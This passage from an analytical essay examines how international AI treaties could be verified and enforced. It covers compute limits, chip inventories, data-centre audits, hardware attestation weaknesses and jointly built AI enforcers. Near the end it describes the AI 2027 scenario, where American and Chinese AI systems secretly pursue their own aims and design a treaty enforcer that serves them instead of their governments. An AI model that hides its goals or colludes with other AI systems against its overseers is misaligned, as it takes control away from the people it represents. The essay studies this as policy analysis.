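There are two reasons to expect low odds. First, a government that planned to cheat would try to build an ASI that obeyed the government and ignored treaties. Manheim thinks this would be self-defeating because such a system would be untrustworthy, but an ASI that is indifferent to other people's treaties isn't obviously disloyal to its makers. A soldier can ignore international law and still obey his commanders. Second, the punishment comes after the breach, so an ASI that considered only future consequences might see no point in it unless it would deter other breaches.

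Manheim says that his agreement would not dictate rules, and that companies and countries would still have to agree on the specific ones, which he expects to be hard. His proposal therefore can't replace a substantive agreement. Suppose two states promise "not to race recklessly". One then trains a much larger model after extensive tests, while the other trains a smaller one with hardly any. Each could accuse the other of breaking the promise, and an ASI would have to choose a standard that the states never agreed on. The agents on the cluster that treated a different idea of fairness as cheating would have the same problem, but an ASI would be a far more powerful judge.

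To set a penalty that takes away more than a state gained by breaking the treaty, the ASI also has to know what the state would have had if it had complied. If the treaty didn't settle how the benefits of AI would be shared, the ASI would have to settle that too.

The proposal could work without detailed rules when a violation is flagrant. If a government signs a ban on secret ASI projects and then runs one, that is treachery under any reasonable definition. The proposal would work best as support for a treaty with clear terms, such as a limit on training.

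### Checking a limit on training

A treaty could prohibit training runs above a certain number of calculations. The number of calculations is only an indirect measure of danger, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can judge what a model might do.

Advanced AI chips come from very few factories, so a treaty body could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner claims. The count would have to be accurate. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁵ calculations and each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training. A run at the limit would then take about 289,000 chip-days. If a country has a million such chips and the inventory misses 1% of them, the missing 10,000 could reach the limit in 29 days.

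This task is getting harder as supply chains separate, because American export records contain little information about chips that China makes itself. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence because they were building their own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

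The largest data centres use as much power as a city and need a lot of cooling, so satellites and electricity records can reveal them. A site with a few thousand chips is much easier to hide inside an ordinary factory.

A declared data centre might be serving customers or secretly training a model. To help establish which, its operator could commit to a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces to see whether the results match. If 1% of the pieces are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Devices that measure traffic on the cables between chips could also help, because large training runs usually move much more data between chips than serving customers does. Neither method detects work at an undeclared site.

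Inspectors can interview staff, and a treaty can protect and reward people who report violations. A large secret project needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk, though talking is much riskier in some countries than in others.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine such methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent approaches: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device that inspectors could attach to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use these approaches to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attack.

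The chips' own security features, for example, could support remote attestation of which software a machine is running, but the state suspected of cheating owns the building where the machine is kept. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access and equipment that costs less than $1,000. Any government could afford that, so the treaty would also need seals, cameras or guards around the machines.

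Interviews, satellite surveillance and ordinary inspections could start much sooner, as they did in nuclear arms control. They might be enough for a coarse limit on the largest projects. A low limit that also covered small sites would require much better chip records and devices that don't exist yet.

The limit would also need regular revision. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, then after two years a training run at the same limit would achieve what once took nine times as many calculations. The parties would have to lower the limit or accept more dangerous models, so they would need a procedure for changing it. The country with the better algorithms would have reason to resist a lower limit. Better verification wouldn't remove this dispute, and by Fearon's argument it might prolong the negotiations, since states bargain harder over a limit they expect to last.

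### A jointly built enforcer

The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a way to avoid continual renegotiation. American and Chinese AI systems together design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between their countries. Both sides then move to new chips that reveal tampering and run only software that complies with the treaty. The scenario illustrates the top step of the scale in some detail, but as fiction it provides no evidence that anyone could build such an enforcer or that rivals would accept it.

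The chips in the story could let each government confirm that the other runs the same enforcer, but not that the enforcer has the goals the governments agreed on. In one of the scenario's two endings, both countries' AI systems secretly have aims of their own, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between those aims. The compact therefore serves the systems that wrote it rather than the people they were supposed to represent.

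Even if the governments could control the enforcer's design, they would still have to choose its rules, which gets harder the more they ask it to do. An enforcer that only stopped training runs above a fixed limit would need little more than the limit. One that also closed loopholes, revised the limit and judged disputes would have something like the authority of Hobbes's sovereign, and each government would care intensely about how it weighed their interests. The governments would disagree over welfare functions, as the two cluster companies did, and if the enforcer was built to resist changes by either side, they could not correct their choice later.

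Other countries would have to live under the same enforcer. If two governments wrote its rules, the rest would be bound by a deal they had no part in, like shoppers when two shops agree on a price. A wider group could represent those countries, but it would have to agree on how many votes each country gets before it could write any rules.
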